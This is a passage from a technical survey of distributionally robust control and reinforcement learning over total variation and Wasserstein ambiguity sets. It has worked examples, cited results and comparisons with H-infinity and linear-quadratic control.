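Suppose the cart's policy pushes it straight to the mark, the landing position has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one centimetre, and the real cart lands one millimetre too far along on average. In units of ten centimetres, W1 is 0.01 and total variation is 0.04. The value function has range 1 and Lipschitz constant 1, so the bounds on the fixed-policy gap are 0.09 from W1 and 0.36 from total variation. But the shift moves some outcomes closer to the mark and others farther away, so the expected value changes by only 0.0004. This error is the same from every position,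 so the gap is exactly nine times as large, about 0.0036.

A bound on the loss of the model-optimal policy must also cover actions that the policy does not take. A push that lands on the slope of the reward has a discrepancy close to 0.01, so this bound is about 0.18, no better than the W1 bound.

An engineer needs the value function to compute the discrepancy. Solving the model gives that function for only one reward and one policy, which may be the optimal one. If the reward changes, the engineer has to solve the model again and use the new value function to compare expected values under both kernels. A W1 or total variation error remains valid for every new reward and policy, provided it covers the actions the policy takes.

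## Worst-case control over a total variation ball

The bounds in the previous sections apply to a policy already designed on the model. A designer can instead account for model error during design by choosing the policy that does best under the worst kernel in an ambiguity set. In this two-player game, the designer picks a policy to maximise the value, and an opponent, called nature in the literature, picks the kernel in the set that minimises it. A policy's value against nature is its robust value. If the true kernel lies in the ambiguity set, the policy achieves at least its robust value on the real system.

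### The robust Bellman equation

The best robust value satisfies a version of the Bellman equation with a minimum inside it. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give a form equivalent to

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of E_p[V] },

where U(s, a) contains the next-state distributions that nature may choose after action a in state s. If U(s, a) contains only the model's distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

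The equation relies on rectangularity, which means that nature chooses the distribution of the next state separately for each state and action. Because one choice never restricts another, nature can minimise the expected value of the next state for each pair independently. Rectangularity fails if the only unknown is the friction of the cart's rail, which is the same everywhere. Low friction might spoil long pushes and improve short ones, so the worst friction depends on the whole run. A rectangular set that contains the kernel for every possible friction also contains kernels in which the friction changes with every position and push, always to the cart's disadvantage, and this makes the robust value lower than it needs to be.

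Designers usually accept this extra caution to keep computation tractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the field, shows how rectangularity lets standard algorithms find optimal robust policies efficiently. A weaker form, s-rectangularity, keeps nature's choices independent across states but lets its choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other.

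### Nature's best move

A total variation ball of radius ρ contains every next-state distribution within total variation ρ of the model's. The coupling definition implies that nature can reach any of these distributions by moving at most ρ of the probability. Moving a small amount of probability from state x to state y lowers the expected value by that amount times V(x) − V(y). The most damaging move is therefore from the highest-value state to the lowest-value state, however far apart the two states are. If the highest-value state holds less than ρ, nature moves all of its probability and continues with the next highest.

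Tzortzis, Charalambous and Charalambous (2014), in *Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity*, describe this solution as water-filling. When the best states hold at least ρ of the probability, it gives

min E_p[V] = E_P̂[V] − ρ (max V − min V).

When they hold less, the damage is smaller than this formula predicts. A formula that covers both cases is

min E_p[V] = ρ · min V + (1 − ρ) · (average of V over the worst 1 − ρ of the model's outcomes).

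For example, the model in the first section put the cart at 0, 1 or 2 cm, most often on the mark at 1 cm, for an expected reward of 0.96. In the worst case for ρ = 0.2, a probability of 0.2 moves from the mark to at least 10 cm away, where the reward is zero, and the expected reward falls to 0.76. The faulty brake comes close to this worst case, with an expected reward of 0.77. The slick rail is in the same ball, but its expected reward is 0.95.

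Some definitions of the ball allow only outcomes that are possible in the model. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that earlier work on learning with total variation balls implicitly made this restriction. Under this restriction, nature can change only the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 cm, and the cart's expected reward never falls below 0.94. The restricted ball contains the slick rail but not the faulty brake. Lu and colleagues and Tzortzis and colleagues both allow outcomes that are impossible in the model.

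Lu and colleagues also reduce nature's problem to a search for a single number η. In a slightly rearranged form, the worst-case expectation is the largest value, over all η between min V and max V, of

E_P̂[min(V, η)] − ρ (η − min V).

Nature removes probability from the highest-value states first, and the best η is the value at which it stops. Samples from the model are enough to estimate the first term, but the second term contains min V, which may be the value of a state that the samples never reach.

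### A three-state example

With the range formula, the robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γE_P̂[V] } − γρ (max V − min V).

Tzortzis and colleagues derive this recursion in terms of cost and prove that its right-hand side is a contraction, so repeated substitution converges to a single solution. They test it on a system with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. Their radius is 6/9 on the 0-to-2 scale, so ρ is 1/3. The table shows the best action in each state, and its last two columns give this policy's total discounted cost in the model and in the worst case.

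| State | Cost per step | Model's probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 | Worst-case probabilities | Total cost in the model | Worst-case total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/9, 2/9, 6/9 | 1/9, 5/9, 3/9 | 3.46 | 6.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 4/9, 2/9, 3/9 | 4/9, 5/9, 0 | 4.10 | 7.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 4/9, 1/9, 4/9 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 2.99 | 6.32 |

State 2 has the highest total cost and state 3 the lowest, so the worst case is to move 3/9 of the probability from state 3 to state 2 at every step. From state 1, for instance, the worst-case total cost is 0.5 + 0.9 × (1/9 × 6.79 + 5/9 × 7.43 + 3/9 × 6.32) = 6.79.

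The worst case adds 3.33 to the total cost from every state. The coupling bound in the second section allows an increase of up to 7.5 for the same policy and radius. It is larger because it assumes a single wrong transition can add the full difference in cost at every later step, whereas the recursion uses the actual values of the three states.

### When robustness changes the policy

In this example the robust policy is the same as the policy that is optimal in the model, because the penalty γρ(max V − min V) in the recursion is the same for every state and action. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the best action or the range of V, so the robust value is the model's optimal value minus γρ/(1 − γ) times the range of V. With a total variation ball, robust design can change the policy only if some action puts probability less than ρ on the highest-value states. Some of the probability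 removed in the worst case must then come from lower-value states, so the penalty for that action is smaller.

Another example from Tzortzis and colleagues shows such a change. A machine earns €100 for each week it runs without failing. Maintenance costs €20 and lowers the probability of failure during the week from 0.7 to 0.4. The owner scraps the machine after three weeks. Under the model, the owner should maintain a running machine every week. In the last week, the expected cost, including lost profit, is €60 with maintenance and €70 without it.

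With ρ = 0.425, the worst-case probability of failure in the last week is 0.825 with maintenance. Without maintenance it is 1, because the machine's probability of running under the model is only 0.3, which is less than ρ. Maintenance reduces the worst-case probability of failure too little to justify its cost. The worst-case cost is €102.50 with maintenance and €100 without it, so the robust policy skips maintenance in the last week. If the model is right, skipping it costs the owner €10.

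Tzortzis and colleagues also prove that the worst-case cost is a concave function of the radius. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, adds no more cost than increasing it from 0 to 0.1.

The range term also appears when the aim is a low long-run average cost, which Tzortzis, Charalambous and Charalambous (2015) treat in *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity*. If the model allows the system to reach every state from every other, the worst-case kernel does too, but only up to a maximum radius. With a larger radius, the worst-case kernel can lose every transition into a good state, so the worst-case average cost may depend on the starting state, and a single equation is no longer enough to find it.

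### Safety limits

A safety limit caps the probability of an event, such as the cart leaving its rail. Within the ball, up to ρ of the probability can move from safe outcomes to unsafe ones, so the worst-case probability of a violation is the model's probability plus ρ, up to a maximum of one. If the limit is 5%, the model's probability must be at most 5% − ρ. Once ρ exceeds 5%, no policy can meet the limit, even one that never causes a violation in the model. Keeping the cart further from the end of the rail doesn't help, although it does in the previous section's widened-set inequality for Wasserstein distance.

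The restriction is even tighter if nature can act at every step. Over 50 steps, it can cause a violation with probability at least 1 − (1 − ρ)⁵⁰, whatever the policy does. Keeping the probability of a violation over the whole run below 5% therefore requires ρ below about 0.1%.

Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance*, build such a limit into model predictive control. A controller of this type uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. Their system is linear, with a random disturbance that takes finitely many values. They require the probability of a violation to stay below a limit β for every distribution within ρ of the model's, and they show that it is enough if

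(violation probability in the model) + ρ ≤ β.

This condition can be stricter than necessary, because this ball contains only distributions over outcomes that are possible in the model. If none of those outcomes breaks the limit, the worst-case probability of breaking it is zero, but the condition still requires ρ to be at most β.

To make planning fast, Dixit and colleagues replace the condition with a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average over the worst β − ρ share of outcomes. The controller keeps this average within the safe range, which also keeps the violation probability in the model below β − ρ. Planning then becomes a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

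The controller was tested on a two-variable system that starts near the edge of its safe range. The disturbance is −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the model. Each setting had 100 simulations, and in each one these probabilities were changed at random within the ball. The controller was compared with an ordinary one that applies the limit β to the model's probabilities, and with one that applies a CVaR limit without allowing for model error.

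| Limit β | Radius ρ | β − ρ | Violations, ordinary controller | Violations, CVaR only | Violations, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.05 | 4% | 3.17% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.15 | 5% | 12.2% | 3.03% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 10% | 15.9% | 4.69% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 10% | 24.1% | 9.28% | 0% |

The total variation controller also had a slightly lower average cost than the ordinary one in all four settings. In the one run that Dixit and colleagues plot, it approached its target more slowly. Each of its planning steps took 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary controller. A simplified version with a wider safety margin took 0.11 seconds and had no violations in these settings either.

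The test provides little evidence about the worst-case guarantee. Even the ordinary controller's violation rates stayed below the limits, so the random changes were much milder than the worst case. The total variation controller avoided violations partly because its limit was much stricter, for example 10% instead of 90% in the last row.

### Learning a robust policy from the model alone

The methods above assume that the designer knows the model's kernel. Often a program can only run the model, for instance a simulator, and learn from the results. Lu and colleagues prove that a program can't, in general, learn a robust policy this way. The obstacle is support shift, their term for when the worst-case kernel leads to states that the model never visits.

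Their example has two states, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. Each three-step episode starts in the good state. In the model, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The system has two versions, which differ only in which action is better.

In the worst case, the system moves from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ, so a robust policy must take the better action in the bad state. But a program trained on the model never leaves the good state, so its data are the same in both versions and don't show which action is better. Choosing the wrong one lowers the robust value by ρ(p − q). Whatever rule the program uses to choose, its average loss per episode is at least ρ(p − q)/2 in at least one of the two versions.

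The usual measure of such losses is regret, the total shortfall in robust value compared with the best robust policy. With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the regret is at least 20 after 1,000 episodes and 2,000 after 100,000. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes and prove a lower bound proportional to ρHK, where H is the length of an episode and K is the number of episodes. Regret that grows linearly with K means the program never learns the robust policy.

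It doesn't help much if the model reaches the bad state very rarely. Lu and colleagues consider a probability of 2^(−H), about one in a billion for H = 30, so the program would need a number of episodes exponential in H to learn anything about the bad state. They also report an error in Dong and co-authors' (2022) proof that regret grows only with √K if the model can reach every state.

The difficulty disappears if the program can sample the next state for any state and action it chooses. Many simulators allow this because the user can set the starting state. An existing dataset that covers the relevant states also works.

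For a program that can't choose where it starts, Lu and colleagues restore learning with an assumption they call vanishing minimal value, which requires the lowest optimal robust value of any state to be zero. This holds, for example, if a broken robot earns nothing for the rest of the episode. No action in the worst state can then make a difference, so the program has nothing to learn there. The term ρ · min V in nature's solution is zero, which leaves

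min E_p[V] = (1 − ρ) · (average of V over the worst 1 − ρ of the model's outcomes).

Everything on the right-hand side except the value function comes from outcomes the model produces. Nature's jumps to unseen states now have the same effect as a lower discount factor. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows as √K, up to logarithmic factors.

A designer can't always satisfy the assumption by adding an artificial failure state with zero reward. In ordinary learning this is harmless, because the system never enters the new state. But a total variation ball allows transitions to it from any state, which makes the problem harder and may change the best policy. The assumption suits systems that have a real failure state. Lu and colleagues apply their algorithm to inventory control with uncertain demand, where the system enters a permanent emergency state.

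### How much data robust learning needs

When a program can sample from any state and action, total variation robustness doesn't increase the amount of data it needs. Wang and colleagues credit Shi et al., in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, with the optimal rate. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best takes about

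SA / ((1 − γ)² ε²) × min{ 1/ρ, 1/(1 − γ) }

samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). The two rates agree when ρ is below 1 − γ, and above that robust learning needs fewer samples. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, it needs about a tenth as many.

This happens because nature makes the states more alike. From every state, it can send the system to the worst state with probability ρ, so an advantage in the starting position doesn't last. To see how large the remaining differences can be, let D be the difference between the highest and lowest robust values. The best state earns at most 1 more than the worst at the current step, and at most a fraction γ(1 − ρ) of D survives to the next. Hence D ≤ 1 + γ(1 − ρ)D, which gives

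D ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ρ)).

With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the range is at most 9.2, compared with 100 in an ordinary problem. Shi et al. prove a similar limit, 1/(γ max{1 − γ, ρ}), and use it to show that estimates of robust values vary less from sample to sample.

The saving depends on measuring accuracy in absolute terms. An error of 1 is 1% of a range of 100 but 10% of a range of 10. If the error must be a fixed fraction of the largest possible range, robust learning needs about ρ/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning, or ten times as many in this example.

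Other ambiguity sets can require more data even in absolute terms. For sets based on chi-squared divergence, which penalises squared differences in probability relative to the model, Wang and colleagues quote a lower bound that is 1 + δ/(1 − γ) times the ordinary rate, where δ is the radius. For sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of samples needed can also depend on the smallest positive probability in the model, because a rare outcome may largely determine the worst case.

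### Where total variation balls fit

A total variation ball describes a system that usually follows the model but occasionally does something different, such as when a pump fails, a network loses a message, or a customer cancels an order. Such systems often have a finite number of states with no meaningful distance between them. For example, nobody can say whether "broken" is closer to "running" or to "under repair". If a designer interprets ρ as the largest probability of an unmodelled event at each step, the ball contains the kernels the designer is worried about.

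When the model is slightly wrong at every step, a total variation ball that contains the real system also allows much larger errors. In the second section, a half-millimetre error in the cart's stopping position, with noise of 5 mm, gave a total variation of 0.04. A ball of that radius contains the real cart, but it also contains a cart that flies off the rail once in every 25 pushes. The worst-case value mostly reflects the crash, even though the designer only wanted to allow for a half-millimetre error. If the noise is only 0.1 mm, the radius has to be 0.99, and nature can choose the outcome of almost every step. A Wasserstein ball, the subject of the next section, limits how far nature can move the cart as well as how often.

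## Worst-case control over a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball of radius θ contains every next-state distribution within W1 distance θ of the model's. Nature can again move probability to any state, but the average distance moved, taken over all the probability, can be at most θ. If θ is 3 mm, nature can shift every outcome by 3 mm or move 3% of the outcomes by 10 cm. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, chose this set because it allows for a model with a small bias everywhere and for one that is occasionally very wrong. It excludes a model that is often very wrong, which they consider useless.

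### A price for distance

Finding the worst case directly would mean searching an infinite set of distributions. Duality replaces this with a search for one number λ, the price nature pays per unit of distance:

min over p in the ball of E_p[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_P̂[V_λ] − λθ },

where V_λ(x) = min over y of { V(y) + λ d(x, y) }

and d is the state metric. V_λ(x) is the lowest total of value and transport charge that nature can reach from x.

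One direction of this equation follows from the limit on average distance. Suppose nature moves the model's outcome X to Y, over an average distance of at most θ. For any λ ≥ 0, the average of λ d(X, Y) is at most λθ, so the average of V(Y) is at least the average of V(Y) + λ d(X, Y), minus λθ. Since V(Y) + λ d(X, Y) is never below V_λ(X), the average of V_λ(X), minus λθ, is a lower bound on the worst case. Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, relies on a known theorem that the best λ makes this bound exact.

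If V has Lipschitz constant L, set λ = L. Moving the next state a distance d then lowers V by at most Ld, which is no more than the penalty λd, so V_λ equals V. Nature can therefore lower the expected value by at most Lθ in one step, which is the Lipschitz inequality from the first section.

In the cart example from the first section, the reward falls by 0.1 per centimetre. Nature moves nothing if the penalty for moving outcomes is above 0.1 per centimetre, and moves every outcome to the zero-reward region if it is below 0.1. At exactly 0.1, nature does equally well either way, and the worst-case reward is 0.96 − 0.1θ for a radius θ of up to 9.6 cm, where the reward reaches zero.

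| | Slick rail | Faulty brake |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward on the real machine | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| W1 distance from the model | 0.3 cm | 3.9 cm |
| Worst case in the smallest W1 ball that contains the machine | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Worst case in the smallest total variation ball that contains it | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The W1 ball suits the slick rail, while the total variation ball suits the faulty brake.

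Nature can also use the full radius again at every step. For the cart that covers half the remaining distance, the constant one-millimetre offset in the third section reached the Wasserstein bound, so it is the worst case for this policy at a radius of one millimetre.

### Unmodelled states and safety margins

A ball based on Kullback–Leibler divergence contains only distributions whose outcomes are possible in the model. Yang points out that such a ball around a set of recorded samples excludes every continuous distribution, and so probably the true one. A Wasserstein ball, like a total variation ball, includes distributions that put probability on states outside the model's support, but a state twice as far away can receive only half as much probability.

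This limit can change the best policy. Suppose the cart earns more the closer it stops to the end of its rail: 1 at the very end, 0.1 less for each centimetre short of it, and nothing if it falls off. In the model, the cart stops exactly where the policy intends, so the best policy stops it at the very end. If the policy stops r centimetres short instead, nature can push a fraction θ/r of the runs over the end, and the worst-case reward is

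(1 − 0.1r)(1 − θ/r).

For a Wasserstein radius of one millimetre, the best margin is one centimetre, which gives a worst-case reward of 0.81. For a total variation ball of radius ρ, the worst-case reward is (1 − 0.1r)(1 − ρ), which is highest when the margin r is zero.

Many control papers use the W2 distance, the square root of the least average squared distance that probability must travel. W2 is never smaller than W1, so a W2 ball lies inside the W1 ball of the same radius. Because squaring penalizes long moves more heavily, nature can push only a fraction θ²/r² of the runs over the end in a W2 ball. For the same radius, the best margin therefore shrinks to about 6 mm and the worst-case reward rises to about 0.91. Guarding against rare, large errors requires W1 or a larger W2 radius.

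For quadratic costs, the worst-case cost over a W1 ball can be infinite. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control*, note that moving probability 1/n from a target to a point nθ away keeps the distribution inside a W1 ball of radius θ for every n. If the cost is the squared distance from the target, this adds nθ² to the average cost, which grows without limit as n increases. In a W2 ball of the same radius, probability 1/n can move at most √n·θ, which adds only θ² to the average cost.

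### Dynamic programming with recorded disturbances

Yang centers the ball on the distribution of recorded data instead of a simulator's kernel. The next state is a known function f(x, u, w) of the state, the action and a random disturbance w, such as wind or a change in demand. The designer has N recorded disturbances and treats each as equally likely. The ball contains all disturbance distributions within Wasserstein distance θ of this empirical distribution.

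At each state x, Yang's method chooses an action u, a price λ and one number ℓᵢ for each recorded disturbance ŵᵢ. In terms of reward and W1, it maximises

r(x, u) + (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N)/N − λθ,

subject to ℓᵢ ≤ γV(f(x, u, w)) + λ d(w, ŵᵢ) for every possible disturbance w. This is the robust Bellman equation from the previous section with the dual in place of nature's minimum. It has finitely many unknowns but usually infinitely many constraints, so a program has to check a grid or a sample of disturbances. It must also discretise a continuous state space.

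Repeated substitution converges, and Yang gives the number of rounds in advance. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, 72 rounds are enough to find a policy whose robust value is within 0.1 of the best. Most of the computation in each round is the optimisation at every state.

When a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that moves each of the N recorded disturbances to a single new place, except that it may split one of them between two places. The policy therefore guards against at most N + 1 disturbances, which an engineer can list and check for plausibility.

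The ball is needed because a policy optimised on a sample tends to score better on that sample than on new data. Under Yang's out-of-sample guarantee, if the radius is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the policy's real value is no lower than its computed robust value from every starting state. This confidence does not fall as the run gets longer, because whether the ball contains the true distribution depends only on the recorded sample and does not change from step to step. The next section explains how to choose the radius.

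### The gap between robust and ordinary value

A robust policy gives up some performance when the true kernel is not the worst one. Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, limit this sacrifice. Let V⋆ be the best value under the true kernel and V_rob the best robust value. If the true kernel lies in the ball, then

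0 ≤ V⋆ − V_rob ≤ 2(1 + γ)L_rθ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

Here K is the true kernel's Lipschitz constant in both state and action, and γK must be below 1. The robust policy's value under the true kernel lies between V_rob and V⋆, so the same bound applies to its shortfall from V⋆.

This is the Wasserstein bound from the third section with different constants. The factor 2 appears because the true kernel and the worst one may lie on opposite sides of the model, 2θ apart. If the model is exact, the factor disappears. 1 + γ replaces γ because the reward may also depend on the next state.

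The bound grows in proportion to the radius and does not depend explicitly on the number of state or action variables. However, a radius chosen from data usually has to grow with dimension for the ball to contain the true kernel.

The bound can also be loose. Suppose the cart can push itself straight to the mark, the model is correct, the radius is one millimetre and γ = 0.9. K is 1, so the bound is 1.9. The worst-case disturbance displaces the cart by a millimetre at every step, and the actual gap from the mark is 0.09.

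Neufeld and Sester illustrate the result with a betting game. A player tosses ten coins repeatedly and may bet one dollar on whether the next toss will show more heads or fewer. The tosses are independent, so K is zero. With γ = 0.45 and a fair coin as the model, the bound is 2.64θ, where θ is measured in heads. The player can always decline to bet, and no strategy can earn more than 1.82 in total, so the bound is vacuous once θ exceeds 0.69 heads.

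### Learning against a Wasserstein adversary

Abdullah and colleagues wanted a method for robots with many joints, where dynamic programming over all states is impossible. Their algorithm trains a neural network policy against an adversary that changes the simulator. The adversary lowers the policy's expected return as far as it can while keeping the simulator within a set average Wasserstein distance of the original. The algorithm then improves the policy in the changed simulator.

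The first version of the method let the adversary use a neural network as the dynamics. The adversary found transitions that hurt the policy but were physically impossible, such as the pole's angle in Cart Pole changing while its angular velocity did not. The revised version restricts the adversary to the simulator's own physical parameters, which keeps every transition physically valid. It is also less conservative than using rectangular sets, because parameters such as friction cannot change during a run. However, the method has to estimate gradients by running the simulator with many slightly different parameters, and it covers only errors that those parameters can represent.

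Abdullah and colleagues report significant gains over both standard and robust methods on high-dimensional robots in the MuJoCo simulator. They also criticise earlier work for comparing robust methods mainly with algorithms not trained for robustness. In their own comparison, a 2017 method by Pinto and co-authors outperformed some newer ones. Abdullah and colleagues constrain only the average distance, so unlike Yang's method, theirs does not limit the model error at each state.

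*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate ball for each state and action. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its value fastest. In a robust problem, this direction is hard to compute because the worst-case kernel changes with the policy.

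Their solution uses the fact that the worst kernel already minimises the policy's value. If that kernel is unique, the program can hold it fixed while computing the gradient, because a tiny change in the policy affects the robust value as though the kernel did not change. If several kernels are equally bad, the rate of improvement in a given direction is the smallest of the rates under those kernels. Such ties are common with W1. In the cart example above, moving many outcomes slightly could have the same effect on the expected reward as moving a few outcomes far.

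With finitely many states and actions, Hafsi and colleagues turn this into an exact method in which every step improves the robust value. On finite test problems, their learned policies closely matched those from exact robust dynamic programming. The match depended on tracking how a policy change affects both the current choice of action and the value of later states. They also trained a neural network version on a continuous control task.

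### Linear-quadratic control

The theory is most complete for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In the classical problem, the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u is the action and w is Gaussian noise. The controller receives noisy sensor readings, and the Kalman filter estimates the state from them. The best action is a fixed linear function of this estimate.

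*Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2023) considers an adversary that chooses the distributions of the starting state, the disturbances and the sensor noise, each from its own W2 ball around a Gaussian. The noise terms must have zero mean and be independent of each other. The adversary's best choice is Gaussian even though it may choose distributions of any shape, and the controller's best policy is still linear in the sensor readings.

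The proof bounds the value of the game between the values of two simpler games. The first favours nature because the controller may use only linear policies, while nature may choose any noise whose covariance matrix is close enough to the model's. The second favours the controller because nature may choose only Gaussian noise. In both games the cost depends on the noise only through its covariance, and for Gaussians W2 equals the distance between covariances used in the first game. The two simpler games therefore have the same value, which must also be the value of the original game.

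In one dimension, the W2 distance between two zero-mean Gaussians is the difference between their standard deviations, so the worst case in a ball of radius θ raises the standard deviation from σ to σ + θ. Suppose a position and the error of the sensor that measures it both have standard deviation 1. The best estimate of the position is half the reading, with an average squared error of 0.5. If the sensor noise may be anywhere in a W2 ball of radius 0.5, its worst-case standard deviation is 1.5, and the best estimate for that case is 0.31 times the reading. Using 0.31 instead of 0.5 lowers the worst-case average squared error from 0.81 to 0.69, but raises the error from 0.5 to 0.57 if the noise has standard deviation 1, as modeled.

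The robust controller therefore gives less weight to the sensor measurements. If it could observe the state exactly, these balls would not change the policy, because the classical policy is then the same for every zero-mean noise distribution.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that with zero-mean noise and linear policies, the worst-case noise distribution has at least as much variance in every direction as the nominal one. In its experiments, the robust policy substantially lowered the worst-case cost and barely raised the cost when the model was right.

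Taşkesen and colleagues compute the policy by repeatedly solving the classical problem and moving the noise covariances towards the most harmful ones. Each update splits into small independent problems. With ten state variables, their method was faster than the commercial solver MOSEK at every planning horizon they tested, and it took about 50 iterations for a horizon of ten steps.

The result assumes that the matrices A and B are known exactly. An error in A shifts the next state by an amount that grows with the state, and balls of zero-mean noise distributions do not include such shifts. Taşkesen and colleagues list uncertain matrices as future work.

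### The link to H-infinity control

Taşkesen and colleagues recall that engineers turned to robust control, an older approach to unknown disturbances, after finding that the classical controller with noisy sensors has no guaranteed stability margin. H-infinity control assumes no distribution for the disturbances. The goal is to find the smallest g, and a matching controller, such that the total cost, starting from rest, stays below g² times the total squared size of the disturbances for every possible disturbance sequence.

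The connection appears when the designer fixes the price λ instead of the radius. Nature then pays λ times the squared W2 distance at each step and has no other limit. Yang solved this penalised problem for linear-quadratic systems, and Hafsi and colleagues also list a 2023 paper by Kim and Yang that uses the same approach. Wu and Ji (2026), in *Mean-Covariance Turnpikes in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, treat it over long horizons. For each recorded disturbance ŵᵢ, nature picks the w that maximises

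(future cost after w) − λ|w − ŵᵢ|².

If all the recorded disturbances are zero, the penalty is λ|w|², and the game is the same as the one in H-infinity control, with λ in place of g².

For other data, the controller's action is Kx + k, where the matrix K is now the feedback gain. In Wu and Ji's formulas, K depends on λ but not on the data, so the controller reacts to the state exactly as an H-infinity controller with the same λ would. The data affect only the constant k, which corrects for disturbances with a nonzero average.

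For example, suppose the next state is x + u + w and the cost per step is x² + u². The table gives the share of the distance x that the control u is meant to remove at each step over a long run.

| Price λ | Infinite (classical control) | 5 | 3 | 2 (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x removed per step | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1 |

At λ = 5, the worst-case disturbance is the recorded disturbance multiplied by 1.5, plus a push of 0.14x away from the target. The policy changes, even though the controller measures the state exactly, because this push makes the average disturbance depend on the state. The zero-mean balls above do not allow this.

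As λ falls to 2, the controller comes to cancel all of x at each step. Each disturbance w then adds 2w² to the cost, w² from the displacement and w² from the push that corrects it. No controller can guarantee a smaller multiple of w², and if λ is below 2, disturbances can raise the cost without limit.

Taşkesen and colleagues note that H-infinity controllers tend to be too conservative, and engineers often mix them with the classical design. Varying the penalty parameter λ is one way to do this, since it moves the controller smoothly from the classical design to the H-infinity limit. The resulting guarantee loosens gradually as the W2 errors grow, instead of applying only to a fixed set. The real expected cost is at most the computed cost plus λ times the sum of the squared W2 errors over all steps.

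Wu and Ji also reduce the computation for long runs. They show that the worst-case mean and covariance stay close to constant values except near the start and end. A designer can therefore use one fixed policy for most of the run and compute the exact policy only for the last q steps. The resulting loss in performance shrinks exponentially with q, however long the run is.

### What robustness costs, and very short time steps

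In *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) compare a robust controller designed from samples with an ideal one designed for the true distribution. They find that the robust controller's excess cost grows at most linearly with the ball's radius while the radius is small, and at most quadratically beyond that.

The reason is visible in one dimension. Raising the standard deviation from σ to σ + θ adds 2σθ + θ² to the variance, and the cost is proportional to the variance. For several disturbances, Martin and Belgioioso show that a policy's worst-case cost is at most its cost on the samples times

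1 + θ(2σ_max + θ)/σ_min²,

where σ_max and σ_min are the sample's largest and smallest standard deviations in any direction. With θ = 0.1 and both equal to 1, the factor is 1.21. If σ_min is 0.1, it is 22. A single radius for all directions can therefore be very conservative when some disturbances are much smaller than others, and rescaling the variables first may help.

Their bound on the number of samples, however, grows as 1/ε^d, where ε is the acceptable excess cost and d counts every disturbance over the whole run. A system with two state variables, one sensor and ten time steps has d = 30, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about a billion. That many samples are enough to guarantee the result, but a controller may do well with far fewer.

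Gim and colleagues study the limit in which the controller and nature act at ever shorter intervals. If each disturbance shrinks in proportion to the time step, its random variation averages out, leaving only the average motion under the distribution nature chooses. They prove that the values of the sampled problem converge to those of a continuous-time game. In this limit, changing the ball's radius or centre changes the value by at most a constant times the size of the change. The proof requires the discount rate to exceed the rate at which the dynamics can drive nearby states apart, which is the continuous-time counterpart of γK < 1.

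If the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly, the worst case depends only on the disturbance's mean, which can lie anywhere within θ of the sample mean. Otherwise it also depends on which samples move. In one nonlinear example, shifting all samples by the same amount overestimated the worst-case speed of recovery by about 36%. In another example, a larger radius made a two-product factory produce more when stocks were near balance, but shrank the range of large backlogs in which it produced at full capacity.

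### Avoiding moving obstacles

*DR2-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) applies a W1 ball to robots that move among other vehicles. The planner simulates many random control sequences, gives low-cost sequences more weight and carries out the first action of the weighted average. It predicts each obstacle's future position as ten samples, and the ball covers errors in this prediction.

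The planner limits CVaR, here the average shortfall in clearance over the worst 5% of predictions. The clearance between robot and obstacle changes by at most the distance the obstacle moves, so the shortfall has Lipschitz constant 1. Within a W1 ball of radius θ, the worst 5% of predictions can move by θ/0.05, or 20θ, if the rest stay fixed. The worst-case CVaR is therefore at most the CVaR of the samples plus 20θ. This is the same as keeping an extra clearance of 20θ, so the planner needs no further optimisation. For a W2 ball, the extra clearance would be θ/√0.05, or about 4.5θ, but the two radii are not comparable, because W1 and W2 balls of the same radius contain different distributions.

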